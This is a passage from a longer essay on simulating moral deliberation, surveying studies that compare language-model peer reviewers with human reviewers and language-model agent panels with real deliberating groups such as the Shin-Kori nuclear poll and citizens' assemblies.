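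Giving more of the credit to revolt makes the slaves' own actions more important, but it does not straightforwardly support Anderson. A member of Parliament who voted for abolition only because he feared another rising had learned that slavery was dangerous without learning that it was wrong. People can also use disruption to support bad causes. Anderson's argument therefore requires that the British learned something from the revolt as well as being frightened by it. Both may well have happened, but the historical record makes it hard to say in what proportion. The abolitionists also helped shape that record. Gresham College's *How to Place Slavery into British Identity* says that they started writing the history of their movement almost as soon as the 1807 law passed, with Clarkson prominent among the authors.

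In the abstract of *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson claims that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can take part. The British case supports this reasonably well, particularly because of what went wrong where the slaves had least say, such as the compensation. A stronger version of Anderson's view, on which only the resistance of the oppressed produces moral progress, would be false, because many countries have laws to protect animals and small children, who have never organised a movement.

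Brown doubts that anyone can know how history would have gone otherwise, and his explanation of abolition suggests why a procedure in 1780 would have struggled. He thinks slavery benefited everyone in the British Empire except the slaves, so there was a kind of conspiracy of silence about it until the quarrel with America gave politicians a reason to blame one another. The American war was still going on in 1780. To extrapolate the planters' views, the designers would have had to decide whether the simulated empire stayed together, and they might easily have done so without realising that the choice was relevant to slavery.

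## Machine reviewers compared with human peer reviewers

Researchers can check simulated reviewers against real ones, but they can't interview the planters of 1780 to check a simulation of them. Journals and conferences ask a few experts to look for faults in a scientific paper before publishing it, and some also publish the experts' reports. Researchers can give the same paper to a language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large amount of text, and see whether its review contains the same objections.

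Researchers compare two reviews by splitting each into separate points and matching those that describe the same problem. A model's recall is the share of the human reviewers' points that it also makes. Experts often disagree about what is wrong with a paper, so a recall of 30 per cent is not necessarily poor, and the usual benchmark is the overlap between two human reviewers. The overlap also depends on whose points are used as the total. If a model makes 40 points, a human makes 10 and they share 5, the shared points are half of the human's but only an eighth of the model's.

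### GPT-4 as a second reviewer

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 review the text of 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature* family journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. GPT-4's points appeared in an individual human reviewer's report about as often as a second human reviewer's points did. For the journal papers, the overlap was about 31 per cent for GPT-4 and 29 per cent for the second human. For the ICLR papers, it was 39 and 35 per cent.

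Those percentages are shares of GPT-4's own points. It raised a smaller share of the human reviewers' points: for journal papers, 11 per cent of those made by only one reviewer, 21 per cent of those made by two, and 32 per cent of those made by three or more. Liang and colleagues take this increase as a sign that GPT-4 finds the major problems. That is plausible, but GPT-4 was worst at finding the points that only one reviewer made, and such points are also a good reason to consult several experts.

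A model could score well by making complaints that fit almost any paper. To check for this, the researchers compared the human reviews of each journal paper with GPT-4's comments on other papers in the same journal and category. The overlap fell from 31 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so GPT-4 was responding to the particular paper. For ICLR papers it fell only to 4 per cent, perhaps because reviewers make the same complaints about machine learning papers more often.

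GPT-4's reviews also differed from human reviews in emphasis. At ICLR, they discussed the implications of the research about seven times as often as human reviews did, but mentioned novelty about one-eleventh as often. They were twice as likely to ask for experiments on more datasets, while human reviews were nearly seven times as likely to ask for ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what that part contributes. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that reviews from three newer models often criticised weak comparisons with existing methods, while human reviewers more often criticised papers for not analysing how much computation their methods needed. A measure of average overlap can therefore miss a type of objection that a model rarely raises.

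### Trials with real papers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a large randomized experiment that ICLR ran in late 2024, during reviewing for its 2025 conference. The experiment randomly assigned half of about 45,000 reviews to receive comments from a system of language models, which pointed out vague criticisms, misunderstandings and rude remarks. Reviewers revised 27 per cent of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9 per cent in the control group. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

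The designers told the system not to suggest new objections. The experiment therefore shows that people will act on a machine's criticism of their work, but not that the machine can find what they overlooked.

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tested that more directly for its 2026 meeting by adding one clearly labelled machine review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Among the reviewers and organisers who answered a survey, 47 per cent agreed that the machine reviews had identified problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49 per cent agreed that they had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said the machine review had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was about poor assessments of novelty and importance.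 People chose whether to answer and knew which review came from a machine, so these results are more opinions about the reviews' usefulness than measurements of it.

The same team also had a language model insert 783 faults into published papers and checked how many the system found. It caught 64 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a model given a single instruction to review the paper. It did best on technical correctness (76 per cent) and worst on the significance of the work (45 per cent). Since a language model invented the faults, they may be of a kind that language models notice easily.

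The system's separate stage for checking significance caught 53 per cent of significance faults by itself, but the system dropped some of them when it combined its findings into a final review. An idealization procedure with millions of simulated critics would also have to summarise what they said, and could lose a good objection after a critic had raised it.

Real people can ignore machine criticism too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly chose about half of 31,020 papers posted online and emailed their authors a machine review. Over the next month, these authors posted 12.55 per cent more revisions than the rest, but revisions were so rare that this meant only one extra for every 200 papers. Some authors probably never opened the review, which came from an early 2024 model, so the result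 is weak evidence about the quality of the criticism. But journal reviewers get answers partly because editors require them, and no editor required authors to answer the machine reviews.

### What 45 scientists thought of the objections

Scoring machine reviews by their overlap with human reviews makes the human reviews the standard, although human reviewers also make mistakes. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore asked 45 scientists to judge the criticisms directly. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms that the original human reviewers and three models had made of 82 papers from *Nature*-family journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

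GPT-5.2 was the best of the three models, and 60 per cent of its criticisms met all three standards. The figure was 48 per cent for each paper's top-rated human reviewer and 36 per cent for the lowest-rated. The models made more false criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. On average, a single model matched 27 per cent of a human reviewer's points, and a second human reviewer matched 26 per cent.

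The models' failures often came from a lack of knowledge that specialists take for granted. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this information internally and does not expect authors to release it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution paper for not correcting a known bias, but the paper included an equation for doing so.

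The models were better than humans at some laborious checks. GPT-5.2 read the code submitted with a physics paper, compared it with the equations and found that readers could not tell which of two methods the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert was impressed and said they did not regularly read code because it took too much time.

### A recall of 60 per cent

If people living near the proposed quarry have ten serious objections to it and a model raises six, its recall is 60 per cent. This is close to the best result in the study by Kim and colleagues, where the three models together matched 59 per cent of the human criticisms that met all three standards.

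The six objections concern problems such as dust, noise and lorries. One of the four that the model missed is that blasting would drain the village's only spring. That objection alone would have been enough to stop the quarry. The company answers the six objections, goes ahead and ruins the water supply. Recall gives the spring the same weight as each of the other nine objections, so 60 per cent overstates how much the model protected the villagers.

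If each of the ten were equally likely to be decisive, the model would miss the decisive one 40 per cent of the time. The figure could be lower, because a model may do better than its average on serious problems. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found that GPT-5 raised 46 per cent of the human concerns they classed as essential but only 12 per cent of the minor ones. The figure could also be higher, because GPT-4 was much worse at finding points that only one reviewer had made, and perhaps only the woman who maintains the village pump knows about the danger to the spring.

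Recall can also understate what a model contributes. Suppose it raises four valid objections that none of the villagers thought of, such as an error in the company's flood calculations. The villagers together and the model have then each found ten of the fourteen valid objections, or 71 per cent. But if the villagers' list is the answer key, the villagers score 100 per cent and the model scores 60. In a more extreme case from *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for machine reviewers, four humans together found 14 valid flaws in a paper and one model also found 14, but the two sets barely overlapped, so the model's recall was close to zero.

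Such extra objections are common. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 26 per cent of the models' points had no match in any human review, and the scientists judged 82 per cent of those correct. Human reviewers can also miss faults. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a deliberately inserted flaw.

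Recall also improves when a critic says more. GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged about 3,400 words, compared with 450 for human reviews, and a typical one contained 36 concerns instead of 11. GPT-5 covered 52 per cent of the weaknesses humans had found, while a single human reviewer covered 27 per cent of those the other reviewers had found. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of concerns, most of this advantage disappeared. A long list may still be useful, but someone has to pick out the important concerns.

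### Adding more machine reviewers

If one model misses the spring, a second might mention it. Kim and colleagues found that one model covered about 27 per cent of the points human reviewers raised, and three different models together covered 46 per cent. If the models had found points independently, the three would have covered 1 − 0.73³, or about 61 per cent. The shortfall may be partly because some points are easy to notice and partly because the models overlook the same things.

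The study also reports that two models' criticisms overlapped about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two humans. Some of this gap arises because the models made about four points per review and the humans about nine, and overlap was measured as the share of all possible pairs of points that matched. If two humans each make nine points and share three, 3 of 81 pairs match, or 4 per cent. If two models each make four points and share three, 3 of 16 pairs match, or 19 per cent. The models in this example would still offer less variety than the humans, because they share three of their four points rather than three of nine.

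Better design can make machine reviews more varied. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.31 for a system whose separate runs explore different parts of the literature. Models trained specifically to write reviews scored at most about 0.02, and human committees scored 0.43.

Human reviewers may be becoming more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured the overlap between reviews of the same ICLR paper and found that it rose from 12 per cent for the 2026 conference to 21 per cent for 2027. The average number of new problems a third review added fell from 6.1 to 5.5. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as containing machine-written text overlapped more than unflagged pairs, but overlap rose among unflagged reviews too. The study can't show that language models caused the change. It also relied on a language model to find and match the reviewers' points, and AI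 models wrote its code and text.

If reviewers get some of their objections from language models, agreement between a simulated critic and a real one is weaker evidence that the simulation is good, because their objections may come from the same source. Machine-written reviews could also affect later simulations if models are trained on them. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), training on such reviews made the models' judgments less varied, though the experiments covered only one family of models and two rounds of training.

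### From scientific papers to a quarry

These studies count heavily against the anticipation objection, that a simulation can return only what its designers thought of. The AAAI team chose five headings for its system to check, but could not have known in advance what was wrong with 22,977 papers. The researchers who ran GPT-5.2 did not tell it which equation to compare with which line of code. However, a reviewer working through a list of headings can find hundreds of unforeseen faults without objecting that the list is incomplete.

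Machine reviewers also have advantages that a simulated villager would lack. Scientists mostly agree about what counts as an error, so a model that finds a mistake in a calculation can show it to the author. But the company and the villagers may disagree about whether losing a sacred hill is a harm at all. Even within science, the AAAI system was weakest on significance, where standards are less clear than for calculations.

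Relying on experts to judge the objections raises a similar problem. The expert on the CERN paper dismissed a request for more openness because the field does not expect it. That was probably fair to the authors, who could not change the laboratory's policy. But experienced sugar merchants asked in 1750 to rate Benjamin Lay's objections to slavery might also have said he did not understand what was normal in the trade. When a test scores critics by insiders' judgments, critics who object to the insiders' norms can score poorly.

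Training data gives machine reviewers another advantage. ICLR has published reviews of thousands of papers, and a model can learn from them what reviewers usually say about a certain kind of paper. It may even have seen the reviews it is supposed to predict. Liang and colleagues used papers that came out after GPT-4's training data ended. Kim and colleagues stopped their models from searching the publisher's website, but some of their papers dated from 2020, so the models could already have learned the reviews of those papers in training. A model simulating the villagers may not have this advantage, because there may be no written record of what they think about the hill.

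Finally, bad decisions rarely harm the reviewers themselves. A reviewer who misses a mistake usually loses nothing, and if the editor rejects an objection, the reviewer can move on to the next paper. The studies record whether an objection appears in a review, so they do not test whether a simulated critic would keep pressing it the way someone whose water supply was at risk would.

Authors do have something to lose when their paper is reviewed, and many did not want machines involved in judging it. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that when the machine learning conference ICML let authors choose in 2026, 29 per cent of papers had authors who required reviewers not to use language models at all. Some may have worried about confidentiality or mistakes, which better technology could address. But some respondents to the AAAI survey objected on principle, saying that machine reviews undermine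 the trust and human effort on which peer review depends, and higher recall would not address that objection.

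## Language-model panels compared with real deliberating groups

Peer reviewers usually write their reports alone, so the studies of machine reviewers tested only whether a model could find objections. In CEV's simulated society, people would also have to answer one another's objections and sometimes change their minds. Researchers can test whether language models can do this by giving a panel of them a question that real groups have already discussed. Each model on the panel, called an agent, has written instructions to play a particular person.

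### Rebuilding the Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 a South Korean committee asked a panel of citizens whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The citizens studied the issue, discussed it for three days and recommended resuming. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) recreated the poll with six language models. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. Each agent was given its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, along with a short summary of each side's case. It then debated with five other agents for three rounds, and the researchers privately asked for its position at every stage.

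They also ran a control, called a sealed monologue, in which the same agents spoke for three rounds but saw only their own earlier turns. The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
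| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting, though GPT-4.1-mini's was narrow. Much of the error existed before any agent spoke. The models' starting shares ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, and reading the summaries moved five of the six towards halting, while the real panel moved slightly the other way. The debates then changed the models' shares by up to 18 points. Hearing other agents did not reliably help, since the sealed monologues ended closer to the real panel for four of the six models.

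The real discussion barely changed the panel's overall share, which went from 59.3 to 59.2 per cent, so it is hard to use as a benchmark. A program that ignored the debate and repeated everyone's previous answer would have matched that result almost perfectly. Many people may still have changed their answers, because those who switched to resuming would cancel out an equal number who switched to halting. Nobody can check this because the committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys.

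Some people certainly made up their minds, since the undecided fell from 35.8 per cent of the panel to 3.3 per cent. Support for resuming rose from about 37 per cent to 57 per cent, and support for halting rose from about 28 per cent to 39 per cent. The losing side therefore grew by about 11 percentage points, although its share of the citizens who had an opinion stayed nearly constant.

The models' training data may have included information about the poll, and all six models could correctly identify the real panel's recommendation. To test whether this mattered, the researchers gave the plant a fictional name and removed the date and most place names. No model came more than two points closer to the real result. GPT-6-luna's final share in favour of resuming fell from 45.0 to 18.7 per cent, a large change given that the edit kept the arguments about safety and cost.

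The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had much less information and support than the citizens. The real session included expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators, while the agents had only two paragraphs of argument and five facts about the person they were playing.

### Agents that change their minds alone

Jang and colleagues used the sealed monologue more extensively in a separate experiment on Korean environmental and family policy. They first asked 640 agents with invented but demographically balanced profiles to choose between two positions on each of eight questions, and compared the answers with national surveys.

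Some minority views almost disappeared at this stage. About 61 per cent of the people surveyed preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising the limit on parental-leave benefits. Almost every agent played by GPT-6-sol preferred flexible work, so the researchers could not find enough dissenting agents to hold a balanced debate on the question.

Agents with similar backgrounds also agreed with each other too often. On three environmental questions with longer lists of options, two Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of priorities between 4 and 8 per cent of the time, while two similarly matched GPT-6-sol agents did so 46 or 47 per cent of the time. A panel can therefore include the right number of people from each demographic group and still leave out those who disagree with most of their group.

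For the debates, the researchers put three agents from each side in a room. The agents responded to one another and often changed their positions, and most rooms ended with a clear majority. But the sealed monologues, in which each agent talked only to itself, usually ended with nearly the same split. When GPT-6-sol's agents considered whether environmental protection should come before economic growth, an average of 5.7 out of six chose the environment after debating, and the average was also 5.7 after the monologues. In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per room.

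Equal averages could hide an effect of discussion. If one room ends with all six agents in favour and another with all six against, the average is three in favour, the same as for two evenly divided rooms. The researchers therefore compared individual rooms, and found that GPT-6-sol's debates differed from its monologues by about a third of an agent more than repeated monologues differed from one another. The largest effects were on whether to solve environmental problems through penalties or voluntary efforts, the only question on which GPT-6-sol's agents had been fairly evenly split. So the agents influenced one another a little, mainly where they already disagreed.

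Nobody ran the same control with people. Real citizens might also change their minds if they explained their views three times to an empty room, and the Bloomfield Track jurors changed more before their formal discussion than during it. But those jurors had just received a lot of information, whereas between 39 and 44 per cent of agents in the policy experiment changed sides during the monologues without learning anything new. It would be surprising if people did that, but only an experiment with people could settle it.

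Another result suggests that some of the movement came from the model's default answer. In one set of GPT-6-luna debates, all six agents in each room began by preferring a better school curriculum to more support for childcare, yet all six ended up preferring childcare. GPT-6-luna also usually chose childcare when the researchers asked it the question without giving it a person to play. Taubenfeld and colleagues, whose debate format Jang and colleagues adopted, had found in 2024 that agents playing American partisans drifted towards the underlying model's own position.

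That is close to the worry that a simulated society would return only what its designers' model already contained. But the underlying model's own leaning does not explain every case. GPT-4.1-mini's agents ended up mostly on one side of a housing question, even though the model without a persona always chose the other side.

### Who is making the argument

The transcripts showed little sign of these problems. Two other language models rated GPT-6-sol's debates as respectful and well reasoned, but they scored its monologues at least as highly. On a scale from 0 to 3 for justification, the monologues averaged 2.15 and the debates 1.95. This difference may mean little, because two of the researchers scored a sample of the debates and agreed only weakly about justification. Still, an agent can clearly give good reasons in a debate without being influenced by anyone else's.

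To test uptake more directly, Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its position and varied only the label identifying the source. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93 per cent of the time when the label called the argument their own previous statement, 75 per cent when there was no label, 34 per cent when the label named an expert as the source, and 18 per cent when it named another participant. The participant label was the least persuasive in five of the six models, although GPT-6-luna's agents still switched 57 per cent of the time when they saw it.

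Charlan Nemeth's experiments showed that people gain less from an objection if they know the critic was assigned to make it. These agents discounted a fellow participant even though nobody had described her as playing a role. It is hard to know whether they discounted her too much, because a citizen might reasonably trust a nuclear expert more than a stranger at the next table, and there was no matching experiment with people. It is odder that an agent that had just favoured halting construction usually favoured resuming it after reading a sentence presented as its own. The agent may have taken the sentence as a sign of which side it was supposed to be on.

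This matters for simulated dissent because the designers write the labels. The same objection might persuade few agents if it is attributed to a villager but most of them if it is unattributed.

Designers can also decide how stubborn the dissenters are. In the policy debates, 48 per cent of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides when their instructions did not mention their starting positions. None did when the researchers added one line stating the agent's starting position, and the line also made the other models' agents switch much less often. One reason to want a real critic is that she decides for herself when to stop objecting, whereas that line largely determined whether these agents kept objecting. The judges rated the debates in which nobody changed sides at least as highly as the other debates on respect and on responding to others.

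### Too much agreement on a puzzle

When a panel reaches agreement on energy policy, it is hard to tell whether the dissenters learned something or gave in too easily. This is easier to judge with a puzzle that has a known answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used recorded discussions of the Wason card selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In the groups studied, about 11 per cent of people answered correctly before the discussion and 33 per cent afterwards.

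Shao recreated 100 of these groups with one agent for each person. Shao gave each agent that person's first answer and told it to reason from that answer and defend it, but withheld the correct answer and what the real group had said. The agents ran on a single DeepSeek model, in either ordinary chat or reasoning mode.

The comparison depends on how one counts silent people. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while almost every agent spoke. The share of human groups that ended in full agreement is 24.0 per cent if silent people's last recorded answers count, and 57.0 per cent if only people who posted count. A silent member with a different answer might have been unconvinced or might have left the computer, and one cannot tell which from the recorded answer.

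Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1 per cent reached full agreement, compared with 85.2 per cent of the language-model panels in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, and the 45 groups were smaller than average. But the planned comparison of all 100 groups showed an even larger gap, and a comparison based on the answers people actually submitted showed almost the same gap as the 45 groups.

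Agreement among the agents was weak evidence that they had found the answer. Shao also reworded the puzzle, replacing the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle but keeping its logic. The table shows the percentage of all 100 groups in which every member agreed. The human figures count silent members.

| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
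| People | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Chat mode | 54.0 | 32.0 |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat mode, other agents hidden | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| Reasoning mode | 84.0 | 12.0 |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 24.7 | 74.0 |
| Reasoning mode, other agents hidden | 91.0 | 0.0 |

The reasoning groups performed very well on the familiar puzzle. On the reworded one, they agreed just as often, but 74.0 per cent of all groups were unanimously wrong, so their unanimity was poor evidence of a good argument. However, the reworded rule was less natural, and nobody tested it on human groups, who might also have done worse on it.

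The rows with other agents hidden come from a control much like the sealed monologue. Each agent worked on the original puzzle for as long as in an ordinary discussion but could not see the others' messages. In chat mode, only 31.0 per cent of these groups ended with identical answers, compared with 87.0 per cent when agents could see one another's messages in discussions of the same length. Seeing those messages roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, but it also raised the share that agreed on a wrong answer from 4.7 to 32.0 per cent.

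The Shin-Kori experiment therefore does not show that language-model agents never influence one another. In reasoning mode, 91.0 per cent of groups agreed on the right answer without their agents hearing from one another, probably because the model could solve the familiar puzzle. Letting the agents talk raised agreement to 100 per cent but made a few groups worse, since 11.7 per cent now agreed on a wrong answer.

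Agents can also converge less than real people do. Shao also simulated a classroom discussion of whether it is ethical to use AI in hiring. Students who had experience of job-hunting began with different opinions from the rest, and the real discussion closed most of that gap. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the agents closed only about a third as much of the gap. The evidence is weak because there were only 20 students in five groups, but it is a reason not to correct every simulation as if it exaggerated consensus.

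### Diversity in citizens' assemblies

The students in that classroom could disagree without any of them being mistaken, as people often do in political discussions. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) wanted to evaluate such discussions without deciding which side was right. The study compared twelve real citizens' assemblies with groups of five agents discussing the same topics, including climate policy, health care and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It included 1,980 runs across eleven combinations of models and settings. In 660 of these runs, which served as controls, the agents answered the survey twice without a discussion in between.

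Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people's reasons and policy choices fit together in a similar way across the group. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates how far they agree with a list of considerations, such as the importance of keeping an old bridge, and ranks several policies. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates one correlation between their ratings of the considerations (ρC) and another between their rankings of the policies (ρP). The index is

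DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρC − ρP| over all pairs

Suppose a group has only two members. If the correlation between the members is 0.6 for both their considerations and their policy rankings, the index is 1, its highest value. If the correlation for policy rankings is only 0.1, the index is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, because they share many reasons but draw different conclusions from them. If both correlations are −0.5, the index is 1 again. The members disagree about most things, but their different conclusions match their different reasons, so a dissenter can keep her opinion without lowering the group's score.

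Two people who give identical answers also score 1, so a high score might mean only that the group had no disagreement to resolve. Flechtner therefore separately measured how far apart the participants' answers were. On average, people in the real assemblies began 18.8 units apart and ended 17.6 apart. The agents began only about 6.5 apart, a third of the human distance, and moved very slightly further apart. Groups that combined different companies' models began about 9.5 apart, only a little closer to the human distance.

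The agents were polite and gave reasons about as well as people in a European deliberative poll. But Flechtner found that they rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged one another's basic view of the problem. When they seemed to differ, they were often developing different parts of the same proposal. Their index rose by about 0.03 with detailed instructions on good deliberation, compared with 0.10 for people, and the uncertainty range for the agents' gain included zero. The gain was much larger for the Fremantle bridge, and the index fell for a Swedish question about begging, though results for single topics are uncertain.

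In a pilot with 60 discussions on three topics, Flechtner gave the agents more varied opinions, but their index did not improve significantly. Flechtner sorted the real participants into five clusters with similar views, had a language model describe each cluster's outlook, and gave every group one agent for each outlook. These agents began 27.7 units apart, more than the people had. They came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people had moved closer on both, especially the policies.

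The pilot leaves several explanations open. The descriptions emphasised the five opinions that most distinguished each cluster, so the agents probably resembled campaigners more than ordinary members of an assembly. The agents were also instructed to hold their viewpoint consistently, and the descriptions mentioned which policies it would support, so some agents may have stuck to those policies because they were told to. However, the pilot did represent people with unusual views. In the Swiss health care discussion, one of the five clusters contained only one of the 56 people, so that dissenter's outlook got a fifth of the seats.

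### Agents built from richer data

These results do not show what would happen inside CEV, which assumes a detailed model of each person's mind. The agents in these experiments were general-purpose language models with written instructions. The Shin-Kori agents had five facts about a citizen, the puzzle agents had one answer, and the assembly agents had at most a description of a viewpoint. The experiments are evidence against substituting such agents for a public now, and against expecting very rough models to preserve the public's disagreements.

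Better data about each person does help. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. In the revised version of the study, agents that knew only a person's demographic details predicted 60.4 per cent of their survey answers correctly, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3 per cent). Adding the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy to 72.8 per cent. People gave the same answers two weeks later 79.5 per cent of the time, so the extra information closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographics-only agents and people's own consistency.

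It also roughly halved several distortions that would matter on a panel, such as too little variety in answers and too close a fit between opinions and political ideology. It did not improve predictions of what people did with real money in economic games. Discussing an earlier version of the interview research, *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that results of this kind concern recorded answers rather than interaction. An agent could predict every answer a woman gives to a survey and still give in to an argument sooner than she would.

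Training can help with survey answers too. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, without interviews or individual training records. GPT-6-sol's Korean agents did no better than chance at this. The European test was easier in one respect, because the model's training had included surveys from the same families.

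The best evidence about better discussions comes from *DEBATE*, in which Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing 107 controversial topics. They then built an agent for each person from demographic details, an initial opinion, the reasons for it and a first public message. Without further training, the agents' opinions converged much more than people's did. Training three smaller models on messages from real discussions reduced this excess convergence, even in tests with new groups or new topics. The trained agents still did not change their opinions quite as people did, but excessive agreement is evidently avoidable in language models.

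*Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that mixed agents with real people in a game. The agents kept to the topic better than people and made everyone in the game more productive, but people found them less convincing and less confident than other humans. Those were much older models, so newer ones might be more persuasive. Still, an agent can contribute to a discussion without having the influence that the person it stands for would have had.

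### Checking a panel when there is no real one

The Shin-Kori simulations would have been easy to believe without the real poll, because the agents had read both sides, exchanged reasons and reached a moderate majority for halting construction. The assembly agents' discussions were courteous and thoughtful, and only survey answers from real participants showed how narrow the agents' range of opinion was. Shao needed recorded human groups to show that the language-model panels agreed too much, and an answer key to show how much of that agreement was on wrong answers.

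Without a real group, designers can still run sealed monologues, change the labels on an argument or rename a power station, and treat large unexplained changes in the result as a warning. But these checks do not establish what people would do. If a panel reaches the same result in debate and monologue, its discussion made little difference, but designers still don't know how much difference a discussion among people would have made.

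Even a match with real people can be accidental. After reading the summaries, 61.4 per cent of Qwen-3.8-flash's agents wanted to resume construction, close to the real panel's 59.3 per cent. But support among the agents had fallen from 89.0 per cent, while support in the panel had risen slightly from 57.0 per cent. A researcher who compared only the second survey would have counted the simulation as a success.

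Success on one question also may not carry over to another. In the Shin-Kori survey, every model was right in at least 17 of 21 comparisons about which of two demographic or political groups was more in favour of resuming construction. On the environmental and family questions, no model was right in even half of the comparisons. Shao's agents agreed too much when they discussed cards, but too little when they discussed hiring. Even with more data from people, researchers might not be able to predict which kind of mistake the models would make on a new topic.

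Where a real group has discussed a question, its members can report their own objections, so simulated critics are useful mainly as a test of the simulation. They would be more useful where no such group exists, but there the designers have to trust that the simulation works as well as it did on other questions. As with predictions of individual opinions, the designers could check the simulation against real groups on a random sample of questions, but not against people who have had fifty more years to learn and argue.

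The checks would also have to follow individual dissenters, since a final percentage can be right even if the simulation silenced the wrong people. The recorded American discussions allow some of this, because Chuang and colleagues know every message each participant saw and her private opinion before and after. Researchers could identify the people who held a minority view, find which of their messages preceded a change in someone else's opinion, and test whether the same messages had a similar effect on the agents.
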